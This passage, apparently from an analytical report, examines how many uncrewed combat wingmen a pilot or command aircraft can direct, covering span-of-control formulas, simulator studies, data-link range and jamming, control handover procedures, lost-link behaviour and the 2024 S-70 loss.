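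In a separate flight, an F-35 pilot used Bashi to direct an MQ-20. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and US Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* mentions orders for manoeuvres and waypoints, and an order to pass on data from ADS-B, the system aircraft use to broadcast their positions. Such an order gives the pilot more control and also more to look at.

After the February test, the Air Force planned to pair an F-22 with one or both of the real CCA designs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. In October 2026, it paired one with a YFQ-44A. ExecutiveGov reports that the F-22 pilot gave a single YFQ-44A high-level directives, and that the onboard software worked out how to perform the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Stassis also describes the pilot as a "quarterback". Neither account lists the directives, so they might have been plays, goals or a mixture.

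The October 2026 test replaced the stand-in used in earlier F-22 work with an uncrewed aircraft that the Air Force is buying. Like the F-22 flights of 21 October 2025 and 13 February 2026, it involved only one uncrewed aircraft, so it gives no evidence about how well an F-22 pilot can divide attention between wingmen. With several wingmen, one may have to wait while the pilot deals with another, and the pilot may confuse them.

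Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, said at a training and simulation conference on 1 December 2026 that the mental load on operators is already overwhelming. He warned that the Air Force risks "drowning people in the data once we get it all connected" (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Cropsey wants an interface like a mobile phone's, complex inside but simple to use.

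His warning was mainly about the information that the aircraft send back to the pilot. A good interface can reduce an order to two taps, but the pilot must still understand reports from several aircraft before deciding which order to give. The phone is an imperfect model because a phone user can usually finish one task before starting the next.

### Deriving the span of control

Span of control is the number of aircraft one person can direct while keeping performance acceptable. Robotics researchers derived a simple formula for it from two times. Neglect time is how long an aircraft can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore acceptable performance.

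Suppose that the neglect time is 60 seconds and the interaction time 15. Each aircraft then goes through a cycle of 75 seconds and needs the pilot for 15 of them, which is a fifth of the pilot's attention. Five such aircraft take up all of it. In general, with *NT* for neglect time and *IT* for interaction time,

*N* = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT* / *IT* + 1,

and 60/15 + 1 = 5. The "plus one" is the aircraft that the pilot is dealing with at the moment, while the other four manage alone. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used this kind of reasoning to estimate what they called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate at once.

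In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time with activity time, the period in which a robot makes useful progress after an order. A factory robot stands idle during setup, so that time doesn't count as activity. A car keeps moving while the driver steers, so nearly all the driver's interaction time does count. The formula with "plus one" fits the car. An aircraft also keeps moving while it waits for instructions, but if it is only circling, the pilot in the example can usefully direct four aircraft instead of five.

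Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots and picking one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. In their experience, entering the command is a minor part when there are several robots, which limits how much better buttons can shorten interaction time. The first two parts also tend to grow as robots are added, so interaction time isn't constant. If a fifth aircraft raises it from 15 to 20 seconds for every aircraft, the span falls from five to four.

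The simple formula also assumes that the aircraft ask for help one after another at perfectly even intervals, and that the pilot notices each request immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time, *WT*:

*N* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

With 15 seconds of waiting, the pilot in the example can direct three aircraft (60/30 + 1 = 3) instead of five.

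An aircraft may wait because the pilot is busy with another one, or because the pilot hasn't realised that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell call the second cause a loss of situation awareness, the pilot's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Their formula handles the first cause less well. While one aircraft queues, the pilot is working on another whose interaction time is already in the calculation, so the formula may count some work twice. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as a way to set an upper limit on how many aircraft a person can control, and do not claim that it predicts the exact number.

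### What happened in the simulator

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula with twelve people, each of whom supervised four simulated uncrewed aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. The participants were students, reserve officer trainees and serving officers. Nine had flown as pilots, for an average of 120 hours, but none had operational experience with uncrewed aircraft. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with thirteen.

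The simulated aircraft followed routes that planners had set beforehand. The participants watched their progress, changed the plan when something unexpected happened, and answered questions from a simulated superior. They worked with one of four kinds of computer support, with three people assigned to each:

- a table of times and tasks;
- the same information on a coloured timeline;
- a timeline with advice on how to avoid busy periods;
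- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

Aircraft waited mostly because the person controlling them had not noticed that they needed help. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing, and made up 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into their formula, the predicted number of aircraft one person could control fell by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the kind of support. The example's drop from five aircraft to three, or 40 per cent, is within that range.

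The 36 per cent drop occurred with the most automated version. Even people who only had to veto weapon releases missed aircraft that needed a new plan. The version with advice did worst in the harder session. Its users spent so much time trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft and let long queues build up. A pilot could similarly miss a threat while accepting and adjusting a wingman's suggestions one by one.

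Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, and unnoticed waiting did not differ significantly overall among the four versions. The extra changes of plan had a much clearer effect: both queueing and unnoticed waiting rose significantly in the harder session. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, which may have exaggerated the pressure. But the participants did not have to fly an aircraft or avoid missiles, which probably made their task much easier than a fighter pilot's.

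The software of 2008 is long out of date. Better mission autonomy should lengthen neglect time considerably, because the aircraft can solve more problems alone. The part of the result that concerns people will stay valid longer, because it rests on Cummings and Mitchell's observation that people solve one complex problem at a time. Newer software on the wingman does not change that.

### Trust and neglect time

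Neglect time depends on the pilot as well as the aircraft. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it by placing a simulated robot in an obstacle course and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. These measurements consistently overestimated how long users left a robot alone. Users often saw trouble coming and redirected the robot early. They also often didn't trust it to sort out small problems, so they gave it shorter tasks they thought it could manage.

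Distrust directly reduces a pilot's span. If an aircraft can safely go 60 seconds without help but a nervous pilot intervenes after 30, the simple formula gives 30/15 + 1 = 3 aircraft. Even if the manufacturer improved the software until the aircraft could safely go two minutes without help, the span would remain three for as long as the pilot kept intervening every 30 seconds.

The harm from too much trust is harder to notice. A pilot who leaves the same aircraft unattended for 120 seconds seems to have time for nine, but each may be in trouble for half the interval. Cummings and Mitchell warn of complacency for this reason. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes research on levels of automation as mainly an effort to reduce the problems that arise when people monitoring automation lose awareness of the situation.

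Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, argued in July 2026 that operators have to build a basis for trust over time, through simulations and exercises (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Such practice is useful if it includes failures, because a pilot who has only seen the wingman succeed learns to leave it alone without learning when to check on it.

### Three to eight wingmen

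Trevithick reports published ratios of CCAs to crewed fighters from 3:1 to 8:1, but says it is not entirely clear how many the Air Force currently expects one person to manage. *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* (Penney, 2022) cites industry studies that suggest six or seven CCAs for each piloted aircraft when the CCAs are attached to one flight leader. Penney expects the gain could be greater if they instead support the whole strike package.

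The formula cannot confirm any of these ratios, but it can show how independent the wingmen would have to be. Fighter pilots also have to keep some of their attention for their own aircraft. If they give the wingmen a share *a* of it, the span becomes *a* times the earlier result, and the required neglect time is

*NT* = (*N* / *a* − 1) × (*IT* + *WT*).

The table keeps the interaction time at 15 seconds. The share of one half is an assumption and is probably too high during a fight.

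| Wingmen | Full attention, no waiting | Full attention, 15 s of waiting | Half attention, no waiting | Half attention, 15 s of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 s | 60 s | 75 s | 150 s |
| 6 | 75 s | 150 s | 165 s | 330 s |
| 8 | 105 s | 210 s | 225 s | 450 s |

Directing three wingmen looks achievable if each can handle two and a half minutes of its mission alone. With eight, each would have to handle seven and a half minutes alone, enough for an aircraft flying at 200 metres a second to cover 90 kilometres. This is a modest demand on a quiet patrol, but in combat a great deal can happen in that time, and the software would have to deal with most of it.

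Even these figures hold only if the pilot can stay fully occupied indefinitely. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. In the original example, five aircraft keep the pilot busy 100 per cent of the time, so a 70 per cent limit allows three and a half aircraft, or in practice three, before counting any waiting time.

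Eight is within the range people have controlled in experiments, though. In the earlier simulator experiments that Cummings and Mitchell review, people controlled from one to twelve uncrewed aircraft, depending largely on the level of autonomy. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on a system for commanding swarms, cites work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots. These people sat at a workstation and had no aircraft of their own to fly, so their results come closest to the columns for full attention.

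The number of wingmen a pilot can direct changes during a flight, which a single ratio doesn't show. The same pilot might lead eight wingmen to the patrol area, where each needs a glance every few minutes, but be able to direct only two once missiles are in the air. The other six would need a sensible task they could continue unattended, or a controller elsewhere to take them over, because a formation that depends on close direction will fail when the pilot has least time to give it. Penney similarly writes that pilots must be able to adjust their level of control in real time, especially when they are busy and the situation is confusing.

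On the evidence so far, three wingmen per pilot is a reasonable aim for simple tasks, while aiming for eight assumes that mission autonomy will get much better. The Air Force's flights with one or two aircraft per pilot don't rule out either number.

### When the aircraft depend on one another

All these calculations treat the aircraft as independent. Cummings and Mitchell state this assumption, and they gave their four aircraft separate routes and targets. But wingmen in the same fight depend on each other. If one jams a radar while another attacks it, a pilot who turns the jammer away to save fuel also endangers the attacker and so cuts short its neglect time.

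Requests for attention also arrive together. In the formula, five aircraft need help at even intervals, one every 15 seconds. If the formation flies into an ambush, all five may need help in the same second, and if each request takes 15 seconds, the last aircraft waits a minute. The formation could lose that aircraft even if the pilot's average workload over the flight looked comfortable.

Dependence can help as well. If four wingmen respond to one order as a team, the pilot spends the interaction time once instead of four times. The formula leaves out both effects because it uses only one neglect time and one interaction time, both measured on a single aircraft. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, argue for sets of measurements that cover the whole human-robot team, to help decide how many robots a team should have,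 how autonomous they should be and when their autonomy should change.

A different approach is to look at how the operator's effort grows as aircraft are added. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* calls this command complexity, an idea it takes from Lewis, Wang and Scerri (2006), who based it on how computer scientists describe the work a program must do. Effort here means the number of decisions and actions the operator needs to complete the task.

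If *n* aircraft work independently and each needs its own orders, the pilot's effort grows in proportion to *n*, which computer scientists write as O(*n*). Directing eight aircraft takes twice the effort of directing four. Loyal wingmen work this way, and the span-of-control formula describes their case fairly well.

If the pilot also has to coordinate the aircraft personally, the work can grow faster than the number of aircraft. A pilot who keeps *n* aircraft out of each other's way has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to consider. Three aircraft form 3 pairs, eight form 28, and a flock of 24 forms 276. Suppose that in each 75-second cycle, each aircraft takes 15 seconds of the pilot's time and each pair takes another 5. Three aircraft need 45 + 15 = 60 seconds, but four need 60 + 30 = 90, so the pilot can direct only three, not the five that the simple formula allowed.

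The pilot's effort stays constant, or O(1), if one order covers a group of any size. "Search this valley" takes as long to say to four aircraft as to forty. An order that short can't specify forty separate routes, so the software has to decide which aircraft goes where and coordinate every pair of aircraft. This is the strongest reason to expect orders to become more abstract as formations grow. A pilot who keeps giving individual orders runs out of time at some small number of aircraft, and a faster interface raises that number only slightly.

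*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) turns this into a design rule. The operator should be able to give the same objective to groups of different sizes. This requires an interface that turns the person's input into an order that doesn't depend on the number of aircraft, and an algorithm that adapts the order when aircraft fail, lose contact or join. The algorithm is especially useful in combat, because without it the pilot would have to redistribute the work after each loss while the enemy is shooting.

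A pilot's workload can rise as aircraft are added, even if giving orders takes no more effort. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of research on people and swarms, reports an experiment in which adding uncrewed aircraft raised operators' perceived workload. It also reports that the number of instructions did not change significantly with the size of the swarm. Each additional aircraft can still bring more reports, alerts and exceptions.

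Suppose that each aircraft sends the pilot one question every five minutes. The pilot then receives a question every 100 seconds from three wingmen, or every 12.5 seconds from a flock of 24. If each answer takes 15 seconds, the flock's pilot falls further behind with every question, even after giving the whole flock only one order. Requests to fire would be among the hardest to shorten. The software would have to answer most of the other questions, or combine them into reports about the group, before the flock's pilot could look away for even a minute.

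## Where the commander sits and what the data link allows

A fighter pilot who cannot attend to six wingmen may have to pass some of them to another commander. That commander could sit in the fighter's back seat, in a larger aircraft well behind the fight, or in a command centre on the ground. Commanders outside the fighter have more time and usually a wider view, but they need a longer data link, which is easier to jam.

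### The second seat

A back-seat officer shares the pilot's view of the fight and can talk to the pilot without a radio. The F-15EX, the newest American version of the F-15, has room for one. The War Zone (2026) quotes a weapons officer who finds the F-15EX's large, customisable display much better for combining information than the four screens of the older F-15E. But a single missile can remove both the pilot and the wingmen's commander from the fight.

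China has built a two-seat version of its J-20, an unusual choice for a stealth fighter, and outside analysts widely expect the second crew member to direct uncrewed aircraft. China also has a wingman design to go with it, the FH-97A, unveiled in 2022. But the second crew member could just as well run the radar and jamming equipment. The extra seat is good evidence that China wants a crew member free to manage information, but it doesn't show that anyone has commanded a wingman from there.

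### The Ghost Bat and the Wedgetail

Australia has tested command from a larger aircraft, the E-7A Wedgetail, which is a Boeing 737 fitted with a long-range radar and consoles for battle managers. The wingman was the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a jet designed by Boeing's Australian branch. Boeing (2025) reports that in a June 2025 trial, one operator on an E-7A controlled two MQ-28s in flight and a simulated third. The operator did not also have to fly the E-7A, so the trial is closer to the workstation experiments on span of control than to the F-22 flights.

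On 8 December 2025 an MQ-28 shot down a jet-powered target drone over the Woomera range in South Australia. According to Boeing (2025), an E-7A, an F/A-18F fighter and the MQ-28 took off from separate places. Once they were airborne, an E-7A operator took "custodianship" of the MQ-28, a role that covered safety and oversight of the engagement. The F/A-18F flew in formation with the MQ-28, found the target and tracked it, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, the E-7A crew authorised the attack, and the MQ-28 fired an AIM-120.

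FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reports that humans gave four commands, which Colin Miller of Boeing listed as taking off, flying a combat air patrol, committing to the interception, and arming and firing. Somebody other than the E-7A operator presumably gave the take-off command, since that operator took over only in the air. The other three commands resemble the plays described in the previous section.

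The Australian Department of Defence (2025) calls the MQ-28 a loyal wingman to the E-7A, although it flew beside the F/A-18F. In the trial, three aircraft shared the jobs that a flight leader normally combines. The fighter supplied the targeting data, the E-7A held the authority, and the MQ-28 carried the missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* contrasts this with the usual idea that fighters or bombers control the wingmen they fly with. It adds that neither Boeing nor the Australian military said whether the MQ-28 could have found the target alone.

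The trial shows that the arrangement can work for one planned shot at a target drone on a test range, but not that it would work against an enemy who shoots back and jams the link. The MQ-28 has since made its first attack on a ground target, which Scanlon (2026) reported on 1 December in *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat drops its first bomb in strike test*.

### Responding fast or concentrating force

*Cockpit or Command Center?*, a 2024 essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the choice between these positions should depend on which advantage matters more for the mission. A pilot in the fight can respond quickly when the situation changes. A command centre sees more of the war and can concentrate aircraft from many places on one objective. CSIS applies this idea to three fictional air campaigns against an equally capable enemy.

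| Campaign | Who directs the wingmen | Why | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-air (winning control of the air) | The flight leader | The enemy reacts quickly and unpredictably | Defending a large area against aircraft and missiles needs a central commander |
| Interdiction (attacking supplies and routes behind the front) | The command centre | Strikes have to fit with missiles, ships and other forces | A search for moving targets suits the cockpit better |
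| Close air support (attacks near friendly troops) | A controller with the troops | The ground battle changes constantly | The person who needs to respond fast is not in an aircraft |

In the counter-air example, two F-35s each lead four wingmen and meet more enemy fighters than expected. The flight leader orders the wingmen to jam and harass the enemy while the F-35s pull back and reassess. In the interdiction example, a command centre sends wingmen to protect a salvo of cruise missiles fired by an army battery and a destroyer. No crewed aircraft needs to accompany the wingmen, so no one commands them from a cockpit.

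The complications suggest that the type of mission is only a rough guide to where the commander should sit. A better guide is who first learns that the plan has to change. On a fighter sweep, that is often the pilot. In a missile raid across a whole region, it is more likely to be someone who can see reports from many radars. The Woomera shot was a counter-air task, but the authority was outside the cockpit, which was reasonable because the E-7A already had the targeting data.

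The pilot also needs spare attention to respond faster, so CSIS wants wingmen to carry preplanned sets of tasks, like plays, that the pilot can assign quickly. Without these plays, an E-7A operator with spare attention and good data might well respond sooner.

A command centre can concentrate wingmen without directing them, which also weakens the case for central direction. It can assign twenty to a sector and let a flight leader there direct them, which is close to the existing US doctrine of central command and decentralised execution. Central direction is necessary mainly when nobody nearby can take charge, as with the cruise missiles.

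CSIS bases its conclusions on reasoning through scenarios and doesn't measure response times or losses. It also assumes that both sides can still support air operations with space and cyber capabilities. That assumption favours the command centre most, since distant wingmen may be reachable only by satellite.

### Taking wingmen from a pilot in mid-mission

CSIS also describes a conflict between the two kinds of commander. F-35s and their wingmen are hunting enemy fighters when the command centre learns that a squadron of enemy stealth fighters is about to attack a tanker or other high-value aircraft hundreds of miles away. The centre sends the wingmen to protect that aircraft, and the F-35s continue the hunt at greater risk.

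If the distance is 300 miles (about 480 kilometres), wingmen flying at 250 metres a second need 32 minutes to cover it. If their missiles reach 100 kilometres, they still need about 25 minutes to get into range, unless the tanker flies towards them. If the centre has only ten minutes' warning, sending the wingmen weakens the F-35s and probably doesn't save the tanker. The order makes sense only if the warning comes earlier or the wingmen are much closer, and if they have enough fuel to reach a runway afterwards.

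The centre has the formal authority to decide. In the US system, the commander of a theatre's air forces can redirect aircraft during the day's missions. But the flight leader may know something the centre doesn't, such as that one wingman is jamming a radar that would otherwise detect the F-35s. A sensible procedure would be for the centre to state how many aircraft it needs and by when, and for the flight leader to choose which ones go. The centre could still overrule the choice, but it would then know what the flight would lose.

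Control then has to pass from one person to the other. A safe transfer would need roughly these steps:

1. The new controller connects to the wingman and receives its position, fuel, weapons and current task.
2. The pilot releases the wingman, or the centre uses its authority to take it.
3. The wingman's software records the new controller and reports the change to both people.
4. From then on, it rejects orders from the pilot, except perhaps an emergency order to keep clear.
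5. The new controller replaces the instructions for lost link, since the old ones might send the wingman back to the F-35s.

The third step prevents conflicting orders only if the wingman itself keeps the record. If the pilot and the centre each kept their own, one lost message could leave both believing they were in charge, or neither. Delayed messages are also dangerous. The pilot might order an attack just before the transfer, and jamming might delay the order until after the centre has ordered the wingman away. A standard remedy in computing is to number each period of control. If the pilot's orders carry the number 7 and the centre's carry 8, the software can discard any order numbered 7 that arrives after the transfer.

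Whether the pilot must acknowledge the transfer is harder to decide. If acknowledgement is required, a jammed radio can block the transfer, but without it the pilot may turn towards the enemy expecting support from a wingman that has already left. As a compromise, the wingman can wait a fixed time for the acknowledgement and then leave, perhaps after ten or twenty seconds if a tanker is under threat.

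An easier way to avoid conflict is to give one person, the custodian, sole authority over the wingman and let others contribute data or requests. At Woomera, for example, the F/A-18F supplied the target without commanding the shot. This fails when the custodian loses contact with the wingman, because the crew of the fighter beside it may then be the only people able to direct it.

### Sharing wingmen between forces

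Common equipment increases the number of people who could take over control of an aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Navy collaborating on 4 ‘fundamentals’ of CCA drones* (2023) reported that the two US services had agreed on common communications links and ground-control segments, among other things. That year, Rear Admiral Andrew Loiselle said the Navy was close to an agreement under which each service could control the other's wingmen. The War Zone's *Navy Carrier-Based Drones Will Be Able To Be Controlled* suggested that a B-21 bomber could pick up wingmen launched from a carrier, take them into defended airspace and return them to Navy control on the way out. If one control station failed, another could take over its aircraft.

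*Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S* (Trimble, 2026) reports a similar claim about allies from Boeing's MQ-28 director, Glenn Ferguson. He says that common interfaces will let American and Australian fighter pilots take turns controlling the same aircraft.

The rules for command are less advanced than the interfaces. In July 2026 General Kevin Schneider, who heads the US Air Force in the Pacific, said that the US and Australian air forces could "start looking at" command arrangements and authorities as the work evolves (Trevithick (2026), in *Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fighter Drones Could Be Commanded By U.S. Pilots*). An Australian wingman under an American pilot could receive a legitimate order that Australia would not have given. A shared message format makes this more likely by removing the technical obstacle that used to prevent it.

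### Delay, range, detection and jamming

A radio order takes only a thousandth of a second to travel 300 kilometres. Through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, it takes roughly a quarter of a second, and a reply doubles that. Encryption, queueing and repeated messages add more. A half-second delay makes it awkward to steer an aircraft in a dogfight but hardly matters for an order to patrol a set area. A pilot commanding from a cockpit can therefore act faster mainly because of what they can see, and much less because the link is shorter.

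Range matters more. Most military aircraft radios need a nearly straight path, and the curve of the Earth eventually blocks it. For antennas at heights *h*₁ and *h*₂ in metres, the greatest distance in kilometres is about

*d* = 4.12 (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂).

A ground station with a 10-metre mast can reach a wingman at 10,000 metres from about 425 kilometres away. If the wingman descends to 300 metres to avoid radar, that range falls to 84 kilometres, but a control aircraft at 10,000 metres can still reach it from more than 480 kilometres away. This is a strong reason to put the commander in the air, or at least to relay the orders through an aircraft.

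A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. To deliver the same strength over 300 kilometres as over 20, a transmitter needs 225 times the power, and an enemy receiver can then detect it from 15 times as far away. A narrow beam reduces both the power needed and the risk of detection, but the antennas have to stay pointed at each other while both aircraft manoeuvre. A wingman that never transmits is harder to find, but its commander won't know whether an order has arrived.

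Jamming means filling the receiver with noise or false signals. With similar antennas and frequencies, the strength of the jamming relative to the order is

*J*/*S* = (*P*ⱼ / *P*ₛ) × (*d*ₛ / *d*ⱼ)²,

where *P*ₛ and *P*ⱼ are the powers of the commander's transmitter and the jammer, and *d*ₛ and *d*ⱼ are their distances from the wingman. Put the jammer 200 kilometres away. Against a fighter pilot 20 kilometres from the wingman, it needs 100 times the pilot's power to match the signal. Against a control aircraft 300 kilometres away, it needs less than half of that aircraft's power. A large aircraft can carry a stronger transmitter and a better antenna, and both can change frequency rapidly, but the pilot starts with a big advantage.

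Relays can shorten each hop, but each one adds a point of failure. If an order must pass through three links that each work 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, it gets through about 86 per cent of the time. A mesh network, in which every radio can pass on messages for the others, offers more than one route. Janes reports that the October 2025 test with an F-22 and an MQ-20 connected the two aircraft and a ground station in such a mesh. A mesh of three has few alternative routes, and a jammer near the wingman can block all of them at once.

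Schneider expects data paths to be vulnerable whatever the Air Force does, and he wants aircraft that can still sense and fight using their own information. This implies that the link should improve wingmen's performance, but they should not need it for every step.

### Why a hundred aircraft cannot talk like four

Even without jamming, the radio channel fills up as a formation grows. Piyush Gupta and P. R. Kumar derived the standard result in *The Capacity of Wireless Networks* (2000). Under their assumptions, the data rate available to each of *n* radios falls roughly as

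1 / √(*n* log *n*).

They place the radios at random, fixed positions within a given area. All the radios have the same range and share one channel, so nearby transmissions interfere with each other. Each radio sends data to a randomly chosen destination, and others relay the messages where necessary.

The formula comes from a trade-off between range and interference. Suppose the area is 1 and the radio range is *r*. Each transmission blocks others over an area proportional to *r*², so about 1/*r*² can happen at once. But a message needs about 1/*r* hops to cross the area, so the network delivers only about 1/*r* messages in the time of one transmission. A shorter range therefore gives more capacity, until some radios have no neighbour within reach. The shortest range that keeps the network connected is about √(log *n* / *n*). Total capacity is then about √(*n* / log *n*), and dividing by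 *n* gives each radio's share.

When a formation grows from 4 aircraft to 100, each aircraft's share of the network's capacity falls by a factor of √(100 log 100 / 4 log 4), or about nine. The network as a whole carries 2.7 times as much data, but 25 times as many aircraft share it. If each of four wingmen can send 900 kilobits a second, each of a hundred can send about 100. That is too little for useful video, but a 1,000-bit position report still takes a hundredth of a second to send.

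The ninefold figure is a rule of thumb, because the result describes how capacity changes in large networks, and four aircraft can probably all receive one another's signals. The drop also depends on where the messages go. If every aircraft reports to a single command aircraft over one channel, each gets 1/*n* of the receiver's capacity, so going from 4 aircraft to 100 cuts each one's share twenty-five-fold. If aircraft send messages mainly to their neighbours, the drop is much smaller. Narrow beams and extra channels raise the capacity at every size, within limits.

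A commander can broadcast one order to the whole formation, but as the formation grows, each aircraft has to send shorter or less frequent reports. The aircraft must therefore process their sensor data on board and send conclusions instead of pictures. The commander of a large formation then has to rely on the software's description of what is there, with little chance to check it.

### What a wingman does when the link fails

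Before takeoff, a wingman needs instructions for what to do if it loses its data link. The U.S. Air Force states in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that a human operator keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times. While the link is down, that can be true only in the sense that a human chose the instructions beforehand.

| Behaviour | What it is good for | What it risks |
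|---|---|---|
| Return to base or to a safe point | Saves the aircraft and keeps it from wandering | A jammer can empty the sky, and an enemy can wait along the route |
| Continue the task | Denies the enemy an easy success by jamming | The aircraft may carry out an order that the commander has cancelled |
| Hold in a set area | Allows time for a short break in contact to end | Circling uses fuel and makes the aircraft an easier target |
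| Stop attacking | Prevents an attack after the situation has changed | Friendly aircraft may lose protection that they are counting on |

A wingman that loses contact with its commander can combine these responses, because stopping an attack concerns weapons while holding, climbing and going home concern movement. It might stop attacking, hold for two minutes, climb to restore the radio's line of sight, and then go home. Even a simple rule like "stop attacking" needs detail. The MQ-28 at Woomera sent guidance to its missile after launch. If contact with the commander fails while a missile is in flight, the software must either keep guiding it or let it continue with less accurate information. A later section on authority over weapons covers whether a wingman may ever attack without contact.

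How long a wingman waits to react after it loses its link matters as much as what it then does. If it waits only five seconds, any steep turn that hides an antenna could end its mission. With a five-minute wait, a wingman flying at 200 metres a second would cover 60 kilometres on its old orders. The right wait depends on location, because continuing for five minutes is usually harmless over friendly sea but could be disastrous near a border.

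The best behaviour after losing the link to the commander also depends on the number of aircraft. Losing one wingman that flies home is manageable, but eight that turn for the same point at the same height can collide. If the links between the aircraft have also failed, they cannot easily coordinate the order in which they arrive.

### The S-70 over Kostiantynivka

On 5 October 2024 an uncrewed Russian S-70 Okhotnik fell near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. The S-70 is a fighter-sized aircraft of more than 20 tonnes, built to work with the crewed Su-57. The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024) describes video in which one jet fires on another at close range and a shattered flying wing comes down. The wreckage is clearly that of an S-70.

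On the same day, a Ukrainian official said a Russian bomber had been shot down near the city, and ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* reported that Ukrainian forces claimed to have downed a warplane. Later accounts agree that a Russian fighter fired the missile. The fighter was probably an Su-57, though The War Zone could not confirm that.

The loss of control is less certain. The UK Ministry of Defence judged it likely that Russia had lost control of the aircraft and decided to destroy it, according to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*. RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) says that the S-70 flew uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory but treats explanations of how this happened as speculation. BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* found no official comment from Moscow or Kyiv, and says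 that analysts consider Ukrainian jamming possible. It also quotes Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an aviation expert in Kyiv, who suggests that the Su-57 may have been relaying signals from a ground base. If so, the person in command was on the ground rather than in the fighter.

Jamming of the command link alone would not fully explain the flight. An aircraft that has lost contact with its commander but still knows its position should be able to turn back. Either the S-70 had no instruction to do so, or it could not carry it out, perhaps because its navigation, computer or flight controls had also failed. The public evidence does not show which, so the case is weak evidence about jamming but better evidence that a lost-link plan needs a last resort in case the aircraft doesn't follow the plan.

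The War Zone notes that keeping a fighter ready to shoot down a stray uncrewed aircraft is a normal precaution, and that the United States has had to do so several times. In this case, the Russian fighter had to fly over Ukrainian air defences to shoot down the S-70, and Ukraine still recovered large pieces of it. An escort can try to shoot down a single stray aircraft, but it could not chase down twenty that had lost contact at the same moment and scattered.

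## How a command aircraft divides tasks among its followers

Twenty aircraft are also too many for one person to direct individually. In a flock, the commander states a general aim, and software divides the work among the followers. The commander can still order any one follower to produce a particular effect, such as suppressing a radar for five minutes. That aircraft's software then chooses the route and when to switch on the jammer.

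### Asking a named aircraft for an effect

A fictional scene in OTH Journal shows how such orders might sound. An F-35 pilot leads three drones against an enemy group that splits in two. The drones spread out to meet it before she has worked out what the enemy is doing, and one of them dives to about 50 feet. She asks a controller on the ground what the drones are doing, declines an offer to recall the low one and lets them continue. Later she tells Drone 3 to target two fighters she has identified, and Drone 2 to drop its target and rejoin her, without describing a manoeuvre in either order.

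The pilot saves time on each order but uses some of it to find out why her drones are where they are. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Working Together*, Steve Fendley of Kratos, a maker of uncrewed jets, says he would like pilots to have almost nothing to do with the uncrewed aircraft except approve weapons. He also says pilots need to know exactly where the aircraft are, why, and what they will do. Meeting both goals is hard because software that assigns tasks well will also change them often.

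### The helicopter and its dozen scouts

In Wassmuth and Blair's story about an assault helicopter with a dozen drones, the pilot also divides the search by calling for a fan formation, because each drone searches the strip of ground in front of its position. If a drone detects two targets, the preloaded engagement rules and threat priorities determine which it should deal with first.

The drone that finds the anti-aircraft gun is assigned to attack it because it is already there, and it must keep the gun in view until the pilot answers its request to fire. Attacking the armoured vehicle requires both the helicopter, which fires the missile, and the drone, which guides it. The drone sends a targeting solution (the position and aiming data for a shot), which appears on the pilot's helmet display. Once she approves, the helicopter's autopilot takes three seconds to line up the helicopter using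 the drone's data, release the missile and return to the previous heading.

At the landing zone, the drones follow a programme the crew planned beforehand. Some land in the four quarters of the field and turn their cameras through a full circle. Half then sweep the tree lines while the other half look for mines, and the helicopter begins its approach fifteen seconds after the survey starts.

A drone's position or the previous day's plan determines which drone does each of these tasks, so no software has to choose between candidates. That would change quickly in a real fight. A drone that is guiding a missile leaves its own strip unwatched. If the enemy shoots down two drones, the fan has gaps. Two drones that detect the same vehicle may both ask to attack it. Wassmuth and Blair also want a mix of sensors and weapons across the flock, with members swapping places to use each other's strengths,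 which requires some way to decide which members swap.

### Letting one computer assign everything

The simplest answer is to let a computer on the command aircraft decide. It gives each pairing of drone *i* and task *j* a score *cᵢⱼ*, which might combine the chance of finding something with the time needed to get there. It then looks for the assignment with the highest total,

maximise Σ *cᵢⱼ* *xᵢⱼ*,

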